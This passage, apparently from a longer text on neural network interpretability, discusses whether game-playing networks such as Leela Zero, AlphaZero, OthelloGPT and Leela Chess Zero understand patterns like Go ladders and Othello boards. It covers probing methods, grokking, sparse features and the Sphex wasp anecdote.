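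Reusing a pattern does not show that Leela Zero has one general rule for ladders. A ladder can run towards any of four corners, in two mirror-image forms, for up to about 18 diagonal steps. A network could have a separate rule for each of these 4 × 2 × 18 = 144 combinations. Leela Zero has over 300,000 weights per combination, although it needs most of them for other things. The rule for nine-step ladders to the top right would apply in a vast number of positions, because the stones elsewhere on the board can vary, so a researcher who looked only at those ladders would find the same pattern used constantly.

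A network could have a single subspace that is active in ladders of all kinds and still use 144 separate rules to evaluate them. Each rule could add its result to the same direction, because the later layers would then need only one signal to choose a move. The shared direction would show that the network treats ladders alike after evaluating them, but it could still evaluate them in different ways.

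Block himself suggests something between a table and a general rule. A smaller version of his machine could combine a few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might reply with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program contained no information about fathers, but it could use that reply for any sentence containing the word "father".

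Trained networks can also rely on a collection of separate tricks. Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb rather than remembering the sums or applying the general rule. A rule can also cover much less than it seems to. In an example from Gary Marcus, which Freeborn also cites, a three-layer network learned from a few even numbers to return its input unchanged. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

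### From memorising to a rule

A network can nevertheless move from stored answers to a general rule, as one of Freeborn's experiments shows. He trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. Its task was to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 110 and 5, the answer is 2. Freeborn used a random 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, about 7,660, and kept the rest for testing.

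The network had roughly 400,000 weights, about thirty for every pair, so no one could have told from the number of weights alone whether it would memorise the answers. At first it seems to have memorised them, at least in part. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but for a long time did badly on the withheld pairs. Then its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose steeply to nearly perfect, although the training data had not changed. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

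Freeborn also examined how the trained network scores the possible answers. For any one answer, the scores form a table with a row for each first number and a column for each second number. One can write any such table as a sum of 12,769 waves of different frequencies. A table with no regularity needs nearly all of them, but 113 are enough if the entries depend only on the sum of the two numbers modulo 113, as the correct rule requires. In the trained network, a small fraction of the possible waves made up most of the table, as one would expect if the scores followed a rule. Nanda and colleagues had earlier analyzed the inner workings of a similar network and found that it added numbers by combining rotations, much as one can add hours by turning the hand of a clock.

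The change depended on penalising large weights during training. According to earlier work that Freeborn cites, a network trained without this penalty keeps memorising indefinitely.

This is about as strong a case as the argument from reuse could have. The network gave almost the same answers to the training pairs before and after the jump, but afterwards one procedure covered those pairs and thousands of new ones. By then, the network seems to have grasped how addition modulo 113 works. Even here, Freeborn says that nothing suggests a general grasp of arithmetic. The network cannot add modulo 114, for example.

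The evidence is also much better than anyone could get for ladders. Freeborn could test every pair he had withheld, and he knew what mathematical form the scores would take under the correct rule. Nobody can test a network on every ladder, and nobody knows what form a general ladder rule would take in the network's activations. Grokking shows that training can replace stored answers with a rule, but not that it has done so in a particular Go network.

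### Reuse that the builders arranged

A Go network reuses patterns before it has learned anything. Suppose a network like Leela Zero still has its initial random weights, and someone moves a small group of stones five lines to the right, well away from the edges and other stones. In the early layers, the activations around the group also move five lines to the right, and their values stay the same. Nobody would say that the network had understood the group.

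This is simply the effect of using the same weights at every intersection of the board. If each intersection had its own weights, Leela Zero's largest network would need 361 times as many in these layers, about 17 billion instead of 47 million.

The network's design made it easier to find suitable weights, but its builders did not decide what it would learn. Training still had to find weights that respond to ladders rather than to some other arrangement of stones, so it would be unfair to give the network no credit. Freeborn points out that Kepler also limited his search, choosing among the simple geometrical shapes he already thought plausible.

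Block offers a sensible way to divide credit between a machine and its programmers. He says that if people build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own, just as ours is our own even if we owe much of it to our parents. But if his conversation machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it and put it on the list. Using the same weights everywhere is like giving a machine a general method, while the ready-made ladder results that KataGo receives are more like the pun.

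Researchers who want to know what a network has learned should therefore set aside the reuse that an untrained network of the same design would show. Reuse between a ladder in the middle of the board and the same ladder a few lines away is very weak evidence of learning. The evidence is stronger if one direction in the network's activations encodes whether a ladder succeeds for ladders running toward all four corners, since the shared weights do not cover rotations. It is also stronger if one direction does so for ladders of different lengths.

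### The wasp that keeps checking

Reusing a pattern can be a sign that understanding is missing, even when nobody arranged the reuse for a particular occasion. For some thirty years Dennett used the example of a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is checking, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual version of the story, an observer moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp repeated her inspection each time.

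If this is right, the wasp handles forty cases with one routine but has not grasped what they have in common, which is that someone keeps moving her cricket and she has already checked the burrow. She looks mindless because she repeats the inspection every time, when anyone who understood its purpose would eventually skip it.

Real digger wasps are less consistent. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre repeated the trick forty times on one wasp, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged their crickets straight in after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried it on an American wasp, which stopped checking after four removals on one day and after seven on another. Dennett and others took the story from a 1963 book by an engineer, Wooldridge, who left these results out, although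 his probable source reports the Peckhams' finding immediately after Fabre's.

In the largest test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had earlier noticed that some digger wasps use the inspection to turn round inside the burrow.

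The wasp in the story is still a counterexample to the premise that handling many cases through one pattern amounts to grasping what they share. A merely possible wasp is enough to refute that premise, just as a merely possible machine was enough for Block. But the story does not justify a low opinion of actual wasps. In other experiments that Keijzer describes, digger wasps inspected several nests, gauged how much food was left in each, and adjusted what they brought for the rest of that day and even the next. Someone who knew only the cricket test would not have guessed this. Researchers who see a Go network repeat itself in one odd position could underestimate it in the same way, since the habit may have a use they have not noticed, and the network may do better elsewhere.

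### What reuse needs to be accompanied by

The table, the psychiatrist program, the untrained network and the wasp suggest four things to look for besides reuse. A network with all four would come close to having an internal model of ladders. These four things would not satisfy someone who, like Searle, denies that running a program could ever be enough for understanding.

Reusing a pattern shows understanding of a subject only if the pattern is about that subject. Block imagines a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. It would solve the same few equations over and over, and he thinks it would arguably not be intelligent, though he admits he has not made the full case. If the person were a Go professional, the computer would play ladders very well. But the equations are about particles and would be the same if the computer were imitating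 someone who had never heard of Go. Any information it had about ladders would have to be in the numbers that describe the professional's brain.

If a direction in a Go network doesn't represent whether a ladder works, it more likely represents something close to that than something irrelevant. Strong players seldom play out a ladder that fails, so a half-finished chase in their games usually works. A direction that represented only "a chase is under way" would therefore match the correct verdict most of the time. To find out whether the direction represents the chase or the verdict, researchers need positions where the two differ, such as a half-finished chase with a stone further along its path that breaks the ladder.

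The pattern also has to **affect the move**. A direction could correctly encode the outcome of every ladder, through to the last layer, and still have no influence on which move the network plays. The network would then be choosing its ladder moves in some other way, and findings about the direction would not explain them.

A further requirement is that the system can **combine the pattern with others**. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition of this kind for human thought in 1982, called the generality constraint. *The generality of particular thought* describes it this way: someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G or H, and that b or c is F, within some reasonable range. If you can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry, you must also be able to think that Anna is hungry. The article rejects the strong version of the constraint and argues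 for a weaker one. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) notes that philosophers have used the constraint for different purposes, and tries to clarify what it states. It is therefore safer to treat the constraint as a guide to what to test than as a definition of thought.

In Go, a and b could be groups of stones, and F could be "a ladder can capture it". A network that can represent this about one group should be able to represent it about another, but shared weights already provide much of that ability, so it is more informative to test what else the network can do with the judgment. Suppose Black has two working ladders whose paths cross. White can break both with one stone at the crossing, and because Black has time to deal with only one, White saves the other group. A network could judge each ladder correctly and still miss this move, because finding it requires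 relating both judgments to the same point. A network that finds the move only in arrangements that were common in training may have stored the combination as another pattern, but one that also finds it in unfamiliar arrangements is probably using its knowledge of each ladder.

Finally, the network needs **sensitivity to cases where the pattern does not apply**, which the wasp in the story lacks. The simplest case is a board with no ladder, where the direction should be inactive. A harder case is a ladder that a distant stone breaks. A ladder may also work but not be worth playing, because the stones it would capture matter less than a move elsewhere. The network should then still represent the ladder as working but choose a different move.

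Measuring reuse alone can hide this kind of failure. If researchers count only how many ladders activate a direction, one that is active in every ladder, working or broken, gets a perfect score. It outscores a direction that represents whether the ladder works, because that direction is active for only some ladders.

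## Testing for a pattern that players already have a name for

Go players have a name for one kind of chase, the ladder, and can reliably check whether a ladder works. A researcher can label as many ladders as she needs, train a probe on a network's activations, and find out whether a direction in them tracks the result of the chase or only that a chase is under way. The method is simple but easy to get wrong, so most of the effort goes into the comparisons.

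### Running the test

For a network like Leela Zero, the test has five steps.

1. Choose a pattern and define it so exactly that ordinary code can check it. "There is a ladder here" and "this ladder works" need separate probes.
2. Label positions. A routine like KataGo's can read out each chase. Half of the ladders should work, since otherwise a probe could score well by always giving the commoner answer. It helps to include pairs of positions that differ by a single stone, such as the ladder at E4 with and without the white stone at Q15.
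3. Train the probe. Take the 256 activations x at the foot of each ladder after a chosen block, and fit weights w and an offset b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 when the ladder works and close to 0 when it does not. Do the same for every block.
4. Test the probe on positions of another kind. If it learned from ladders running to the top right in nearly empty positions, try it on ladders running to the bottom left in crowded ones.
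5. Train the same sort of probe on the raw board, and again on the activations with the labels shuffled, and compare the scores.

The raw board already determines whether a ladder works, so the network cannot add information about it, but its layers can make that information easier to use. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an image, which contains the same information after encryption but is much harder to use. If a linear probe gets 70% of ladders right from Leela Zero's 6,498 input numbers and 95% from its activations, the network has made the answer far easier to extract. If the scores are 70% and 71%, the network has done almost nothing that a linear probe can detect.

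Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. With 256 weights and an offset, a linear probe can fit any labels on 257 positions, barring coincidences, so a perfect score on a training set of that size is not evidence that the network encodes the pattern. On new positions, a probe trained on shuffled labels should fall to 50% accuracy. A stricter test gives all positions from the same game the same random label. If the probe still beats 50% on new positions, it is recognising games, and the training and test sets must contain positions from the same games.

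### Measuring reuse with angles

Each probe gives a direction, so researchers can compare probes trained on different kinds of ladder. Suppose they train one on ladders in the left part of the board, one on ladders in the centre and one on ladders on the right. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three of the 256 weights differ from zero, and that the probes give these directions, each of length 1:

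- left: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- centre: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- right: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The cosine of the angle between two such directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. For left and centre, the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For left and right, it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or about 69 degrees.

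The cosine of 0.36 between the left and right probes is far larger than chance would produce, though their directions are not the same. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√256, or 0.06. Activations are not spread evenly in all directions, however, so a fairer benchmark is the cosine between a ladder probe and probes for unrelated patterns in the same network.

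The two probes can also have a low cosine even when the network reuses the pattern. If two activations always rise and fall together, one probe may put all its weight on one of them and the other probe on the other. Their cosine is then 0, although they give the same answer in every position. Applying the left probe directly to ladders on the right can reveal such reuse. If it classifies them as well as the right probe does, the low cosine is little evidence against reuse.

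When a pattern takes up several directions, researchers compare subspaces by their principal angles. They find the two unit vectors, one in each subspace, with the largest cosine between them. They then find the next such pair at right angles to the earlier ones, and repeat until one subspace has no directions left. If the columns of matrices A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

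For example, suppose one plane contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the planes share one direction and are 53 degrees apart in the other. If the planes came from ladders running to two different corners, the network might be using the same direction for both to encode whether the ladder works, but different directions to encode the length of the chase.

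Subspaces need a higher benchmark than single directions because the method searches for the best match between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space, the largest cosine is typically about 0.35. Someone who compared that with 0.06, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions, would mistake chance overlap for reuse.

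### Chess ideas in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, and took many of theirs from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. The positions came from 100,000 games in a chess database. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 blocks with 16,384 activations after each, so they penalised large weights to make each probe rely on only a few activations. They scored the probes for numerical concepts by

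r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. As controls, they trained probes on the network's input and on random numbers.

Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² was very low before 16,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, but by 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth block onwards. Many other concepts began to become readable at around 32,000 steps, while the network's preferred opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results, so this order of events was probably not an accident of the first run.

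Concepts also differed in where they appeared. Whether a player could capture the opponent's queen became steadily easier to read over the early blocks. The threat of checkmate became easier to read through the whole network, which McGrath and colleagues take as evidence that the network computes the consequences of the opponent's next move. But Stockfish's general score for threats was easiest to read at an early block and much harder later. The network may have used this information and discarded it, or recoded it in a way that a linear probe could not read. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed it. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to read anywhere in the network. The penalty on weights may partly explain this, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

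In the twelve positions that the probe rated furthest above Stockfish's rating for White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore captures that are about to happen because its search plays them out first, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them itself. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, but its output was closer to AlphaZero's own evaluation of the position. When a probe predicts a human concept well, it therefore shows that the network represents something similar to that concept, but the two may still differ in cases that matter.

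This work was limited to ideas that people could already write as code, and it measured only correlation. Later researchers used sparse features and concept vectors to look for patterns that nobody had listed, and they altered activations to find out which patterns a network uses.

### Go players' vocabulary

Many Go terms are too vague to turn into code, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used written comments on real games instead. They collected 9,524 games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers, and trained linear probes to predict from a position whether the comment on it contained a given word. They tested 30 Go terms and 60 ordinary words on two networks. One had learned by imitating moves from 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, by reinforcement learning similar to AlphaGo Zero's.

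Tomlin and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranks a position whose comment contains the word above one whose comment does not, so guessing gives 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, scored 0.91 on both networks. "Atari" scored 0.69 on the imitating network and 0.73 on ELF OpenGo, perhaps because reviewers rarely mention what both players can see. Go terms scored higher than ordinary words overall, but the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari". The researchers think this word tends to appear alongside certain Go ideas. A probe can evidently predict a word even if nothing in the network corresponds to its meaning.

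Tomlin and colleagues also used hand-written rules to label cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board. These labels were much easier to read from the network layers than words were, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98, and the information appeared in earlier layers. Ladders had by far the lowest scores. Tomlin and colleagues connect this with Go programs' well-known difficulty with ladders, and the imitating network often played them wrongly.

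Their label, however, marks a crossing if it is the last liberty of a player's group and a stone there would give the group exactly two liberties, regardless of whether the ladder works. In the ladder at E4, after Black has played F4, E5 meets this condition for White whether or not there is a white stone at Q15. The probe therefore tested for moves that start or continue a chase, and its low score is no evidence about whether either network could tell how the chase would end. Later work on Leela Zero came closer to testing that by changing the activations connected with ladders and observing the policy.

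### A network that never sees the board

In chess and Go, the network receives the position as input, but the best-known probing studies use an Othello network that does not. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs in several directions.

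Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and 512 activations for each move. Its task is to predict a legal next move, not necessarily a good one, and its input contains no description of the board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to a crow that has listened to many games from outside a window and begins to call out moves. If nearly all of these moves are legal, it is natural to suppose that the crow is somehow keeping track of the discs.

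After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

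Li and colleagues then trained probes on OthelloGPT to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, against about 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

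That conclusion depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes could read almost the whole board.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy at the earliest point tested | Best accuracy |
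|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | With an extra layer | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the commonest state of each square at that stage of the game gives 61.8%.

Algebra shows why the linear probe did worse than the probe with an extra layer. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe can only compute a sum of the form αm + βt + γ. The sums for the two black cases add up to 2γ, and so do the sums for the two white cases, so no threshold can have both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. The probe with an extra layer succeeded because it could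 compute whether m and t match.

So a probe can fail because its labels describe the right information in the wrong terms. Leela Zero's input also separates the stones of the player to move from the opponent's, so a ladder probe trained on labels such as "Black can capture" might fail where one trained on "the player to move can capture" would succeed.

### One board or many local rules?

By 2025 the standard description of OthelloGPT, as summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), was that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Interventions support this, because changing a disc in the representation usually changes the predicted moves to match. But the description does not specify how the network works out the board. It could have something like a general rule for turning discs over, or many rules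 for particular squares.

Researchers who traced individual neurons in OthelloGPT in 2024 found evidence of specific rules. One neuron becomes active when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is only roughly right, since it also applies when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the result. It also doesn't cover the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT relies on a large collection of such rules, although they could not rule out that it also uses a general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* made the search systematic by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the neurons that implement the trapping condition are concentrated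 in layers 5 and 6.

The network's design helps explain why it works this way. A person following a game updates the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot feed its finished board back in as the starting point for the next move. To replay a game one move at a time, it would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and OthelloGPT has only eight. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe worked even on a version with a single layer, which could not replay a game move by move.

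The network sometimes finds legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, the predicted moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one at which all 64 squares first became readable. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and a move to any one of them is more likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network uses several ways of finding legal moves in parallel.

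Evidence on the other side comes from Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states. If the network had learned every square separately, these directions need not have much to do with one another. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that describes each square by a vector r of 52 numbers and each state by a vector f of two. It scores a combination of square and state as

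rᵀBf

where B is a 52-by-2 matrix computed from the activations. The same f for "mine" has to work on every square. This probe was 99% accurate with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary one. When they compressed the ordinary probe to about the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and states, accuracy fell to 85%.

The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, which the network had never been given. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. In a control that replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same positions, considerably more of the nearest vectors belonged to unrelated squares. Lee and colleagues claim only that OthelloGPT's directions can be described in this way, not that the network uses this structure in its computation.

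These findings are compatible because the network can store its conclusions about the board in one orderly format and still reach them by hundreds of local rules. The imaginary Go network works similarly, with 144 separate ladder rules that all add their results to the same direction. This also fits Freeborn's hypothesis that networks tend to understand real regularities in pieces. OthelloGPT appears to have a model of the current board, but there is little evidence that it has a compact version of the rule by which discs change colour.

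### The same directions in different games

Training a single network on several games is one way to test how general its board representation is. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello and three variants, two games at a time. They then trained separate probes for the two games and measured the cosines between matching directions, such as the two directions for "C3 is mine".

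In the mildest variant, only the outermost two trapped discs in a line change colour. The cosine similarity between the directions that represent the board in this variant and in ordinary Othello was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. In a second variant, the game starts from a different position, the rule for legal moves is different, and trapped discs leave the board. The similarity was about 0.67, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. When Chawla and colleagues altered the represented board, the directions for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as the variant's own. These results are much better evidence of reuse than one game could provide, because the network had to use the representation under different rules.

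The remaining variant keeps the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the names of the moves. The cosine between the two games' directions was no higher than chance, but it rose to 0.98 when Chawla and colleagues applied the rotation that best aligned them. The network had arranged the squares and states in the same way for both games and only rotated the whole arrangement. It did not reuse the directions themselves, but two unrelated representations would not match so closely.

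The result had to be compared with a control, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can be chosen so freely that even randomised probes reached a cosine of 0.68 after alignment. Without that comparison, a cosine of 0.68 would have seemed meaningful.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used a similar alignment to compare seven language models they had trained on Othello. They object that probes may pick up accidental correlations and cannot show how a network arranges its information as a whole. So they lined up the models' activations with one another, in some tests without indicating which activations came from the same position. The match was as high as 99%, which they consider stronger evidence for a model of the board than the earlier probes.

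That seems too generous, because the activations came from the final layer, just before the output, and all seven models had learned to output the same thing, legal moves. Some agreement would be expected there whether or not the models represent the board in the same way. With the full set of random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the rate would have stayed below 0.2%.

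### What a successful probe cannot show

A probe can find information in a network, but only an intervention can test whether the network uses it. A probe also cannot prove that a direction represents the intended pattern rather than something that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues note that testing on new positions does not solve this, because whatever accompanies the pattern in the training positions may accompany it in the test positions too. Sometimes the two are inseparable even in principle. For instance, removing a queen that shields its king from attack always puts the king in check. The two are easier to separate in ladders, since a stone at Q15 changes whether the ladder works without changing the chase around E4.

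Legal moves are an easier target for a probe than they appear. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on OthelloGPT could accurately separate legal from illegal moves. But the network's last step scores each move with a weighted sum of activations, so any version that plays legally must make legality readable by then. Their probes could also distinguish between kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square and failing to trap a disc. This is more interesting, because the network never has to output why a move is illegal. Even so, a probe might compute the reason from the represented board without the network ever classifying the mistake.

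An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee that the network treats the same position the same way each time. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and others on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. It predicted a move after one sequence of play but rejected the same move after another sequence that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Championship games cover only a narrow range of positions, so a network can do well on them without learning to ignore how a position was reached.

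Leela Zero could have a similar weakness, since its input includes the current position and the seven before it. A researcher can check by giving it the same ladder with several different histories, none of which affects which moves are legal. The probe's reading of the activations should be the same every time, and so should the network's preference for starting the chase or leaving it alone.

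## Finding and naming patterns nobody listed in advance

A network trained by self-play may rely on patterns that no player has noticed, and nobody can write the labels needed to probe for them. The alternative is to have an algorithm split the network's activations into recurring parts, then work out what each part represents. McGrath and colleagues tried this on AlphaZero alongside their probes and found several parts that people could interpret. Two later studies of chess networks took this approach much further, and in both, naming a pattern was harder than finding it.

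### Splitting a network into sparse features

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. Its network is a transformer with 15 layers and 1,024 activations for each of the 64 squares. Without search, the network solved 99.6% of the mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of the mate-in-five puzzles it was tested on.

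Inspecting the 1,024 activations one at a time reveals little. A network can represent many more patterns than it has activations, as long as few of them occur at once, so each activation contributes to many unrelated patterns. Researchers call this superposition. Lin and colleagues dealt with it by training a simpler substitute for each part of each layer:

1. Record what goes into the part and what comes out, for 800 million squares taken from online games.
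2. From the input x, compute 16,384 numbers, keep the 30 largest and set the rest to zero. Rebuild the output from those 30. In symbols, z = Top-30(Wx + b) and ŷ = Vz + c, and training adjusts W, V, b and c so that ŷ comes close to the real output. Each of the 16,384 numbers is a feature.
3. Pick a feature, look at the squares where it is most active, and guess what they have in common.
4. Turn the guess into a rule that code can check, such as "there is an enemy knight on this square".
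5. Count how often the rule and the feature agree.

Because only 30 features can be active on a square, each tends to specialise. Three chess players rated how consistent the active squares were for each neuron or feature, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which of the two they were looking at. The network's original neurons averaged 2.05, and the features that replaced them averaged 4.15.

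Each layer also has an attention part, which brings in information from other squares. Its substitute works similarly, and also shows which other squares made a feature active. The substitute's features averaged 3.73, although the players could not see those other squares.

The substitutes only approximate what each part computes. They account for more than 60% of the variation, but in some layers not much more, and a pattern found only in the unexplained variation will not appear among the features.

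### Precision and recall

Two numbers measure how well a label fits. Precision is the share of the squares where the feature is active that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of the squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active. Lin and colleagues counted a feature as active when it exceeded 10% of its maximum. These are some of their results:

| What the rule checks | Precision | Recall |
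|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| The player's own bishop can reach this square | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The square has the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| The enemy queen threatens mate in one here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The network's preferred move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The knight detector has a perfect label, but it is in the first layer and repeats something the network receives as input. The mate-threat feature is more interesting, but its label is much worse. Of every 1,000 squares that satisfy the mate-threat rule, the feature is active on 100. Those 100 make up 67% of the squares where it is active, so it is also active on about 49 squares where there is no such threat.

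When the mate-threat feature is active, there probably is a threat, but we can infer almost nothing when it is inactive, because its recall is low and it misses nine threats out of ten. Someone who took the feature's name at face value might conclude from its inactivity that the network had overlooked a mate, but they would have no grounds for that conclusion.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to labels that are too coarse. The feature may respond only to one sort of mate threat, say by a queen that a bishop supports, while other features cover the rest. Researchers call this feature splitting. If that is right, a narrower rule would raise recall but not precision, the share of active squares that satisfy the rule, because narrowing a rule only removes matches. Splitting therefore doesn't explain why precision is only 67%. Lin and colleagues suggest that weak, irrelevant activity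 on other squares accounts for some of the shortfall. The feature may instead respond to something that merely overlaps with mate threats, such as an exposed king, in which case narrowing the rule would not produce the right name.

Precision also has to be compared with how often the rule holds overall. Exactly half the squares on a chessboard are the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would score 50% on that rule. Mate threats are much rarer, so 67% precision on them is better than it looks. The king's-colour feature is also active on only about one in twelve of the squares its label describes, so the label omits whatever distinguishes those squares from the rest.

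A feature's name can also differ from the rule used to test it. One feature in the same list is labeled "checkmate target", for squares where the player's own queen or rook could give mate, but Lin and colleagues tested it against a rule about giving check, which is far more common. Its precision of 64.5% and recall of 75.2% are scores for the rule about check.

Lin and colleagues present their published list of 21 entries as a selection. The network has 491,520 features, with 15 layers, two parts per layer and 16,384 features per part. The list shows that some features have good labels, but not what share of them do. Lin and colleagues also report that they had trouble interpreting some features and that language models could not yet label features reliably.

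Suppose a researcher applied this method to the imaginary Go network with 144 separate ladder rules and found a feature that was active in every working ladder of one kind and nowhere else. Its precision would be 100%, but if all 144 kinds were equally common, its recall would be only 0.7%. Calling it "the ladder feature" would suggest that the network has one general mechanism when it has 144 special ones. A better measure is joint recall, which counts a working ladder as covered if any feature in a chosen group is active. If the group's joint recall is close to 100% and each member's recall is tiny, the network handles different ladders separately. But the number of features in the group depends partly on the researcher's decision to allow 16,384 features and keep 30, so it is not a count of the network's mechanisms.

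Human labels may also fit less well deeper in a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas such as control of the centre in another chess transformer. They detected them with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Guessing would give 50% if half the test positions contained the idea. They describe the deeper representations as alien. They may be right, but the network may only have recoded the information, as AlphaZero may have done with Stockfish's score for threats.

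### Searching for ideas that people lack

Most of the features in a chess network will correspond to things players already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the exceptions. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, by which they mean useful information with everything irrelevant removed, and represent it by a vector v of weights on the activations in one layer. To find it, they minimise

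‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to constraints that say where the concept should be more present and where less. This sum is called the L1 norm, and making it small pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

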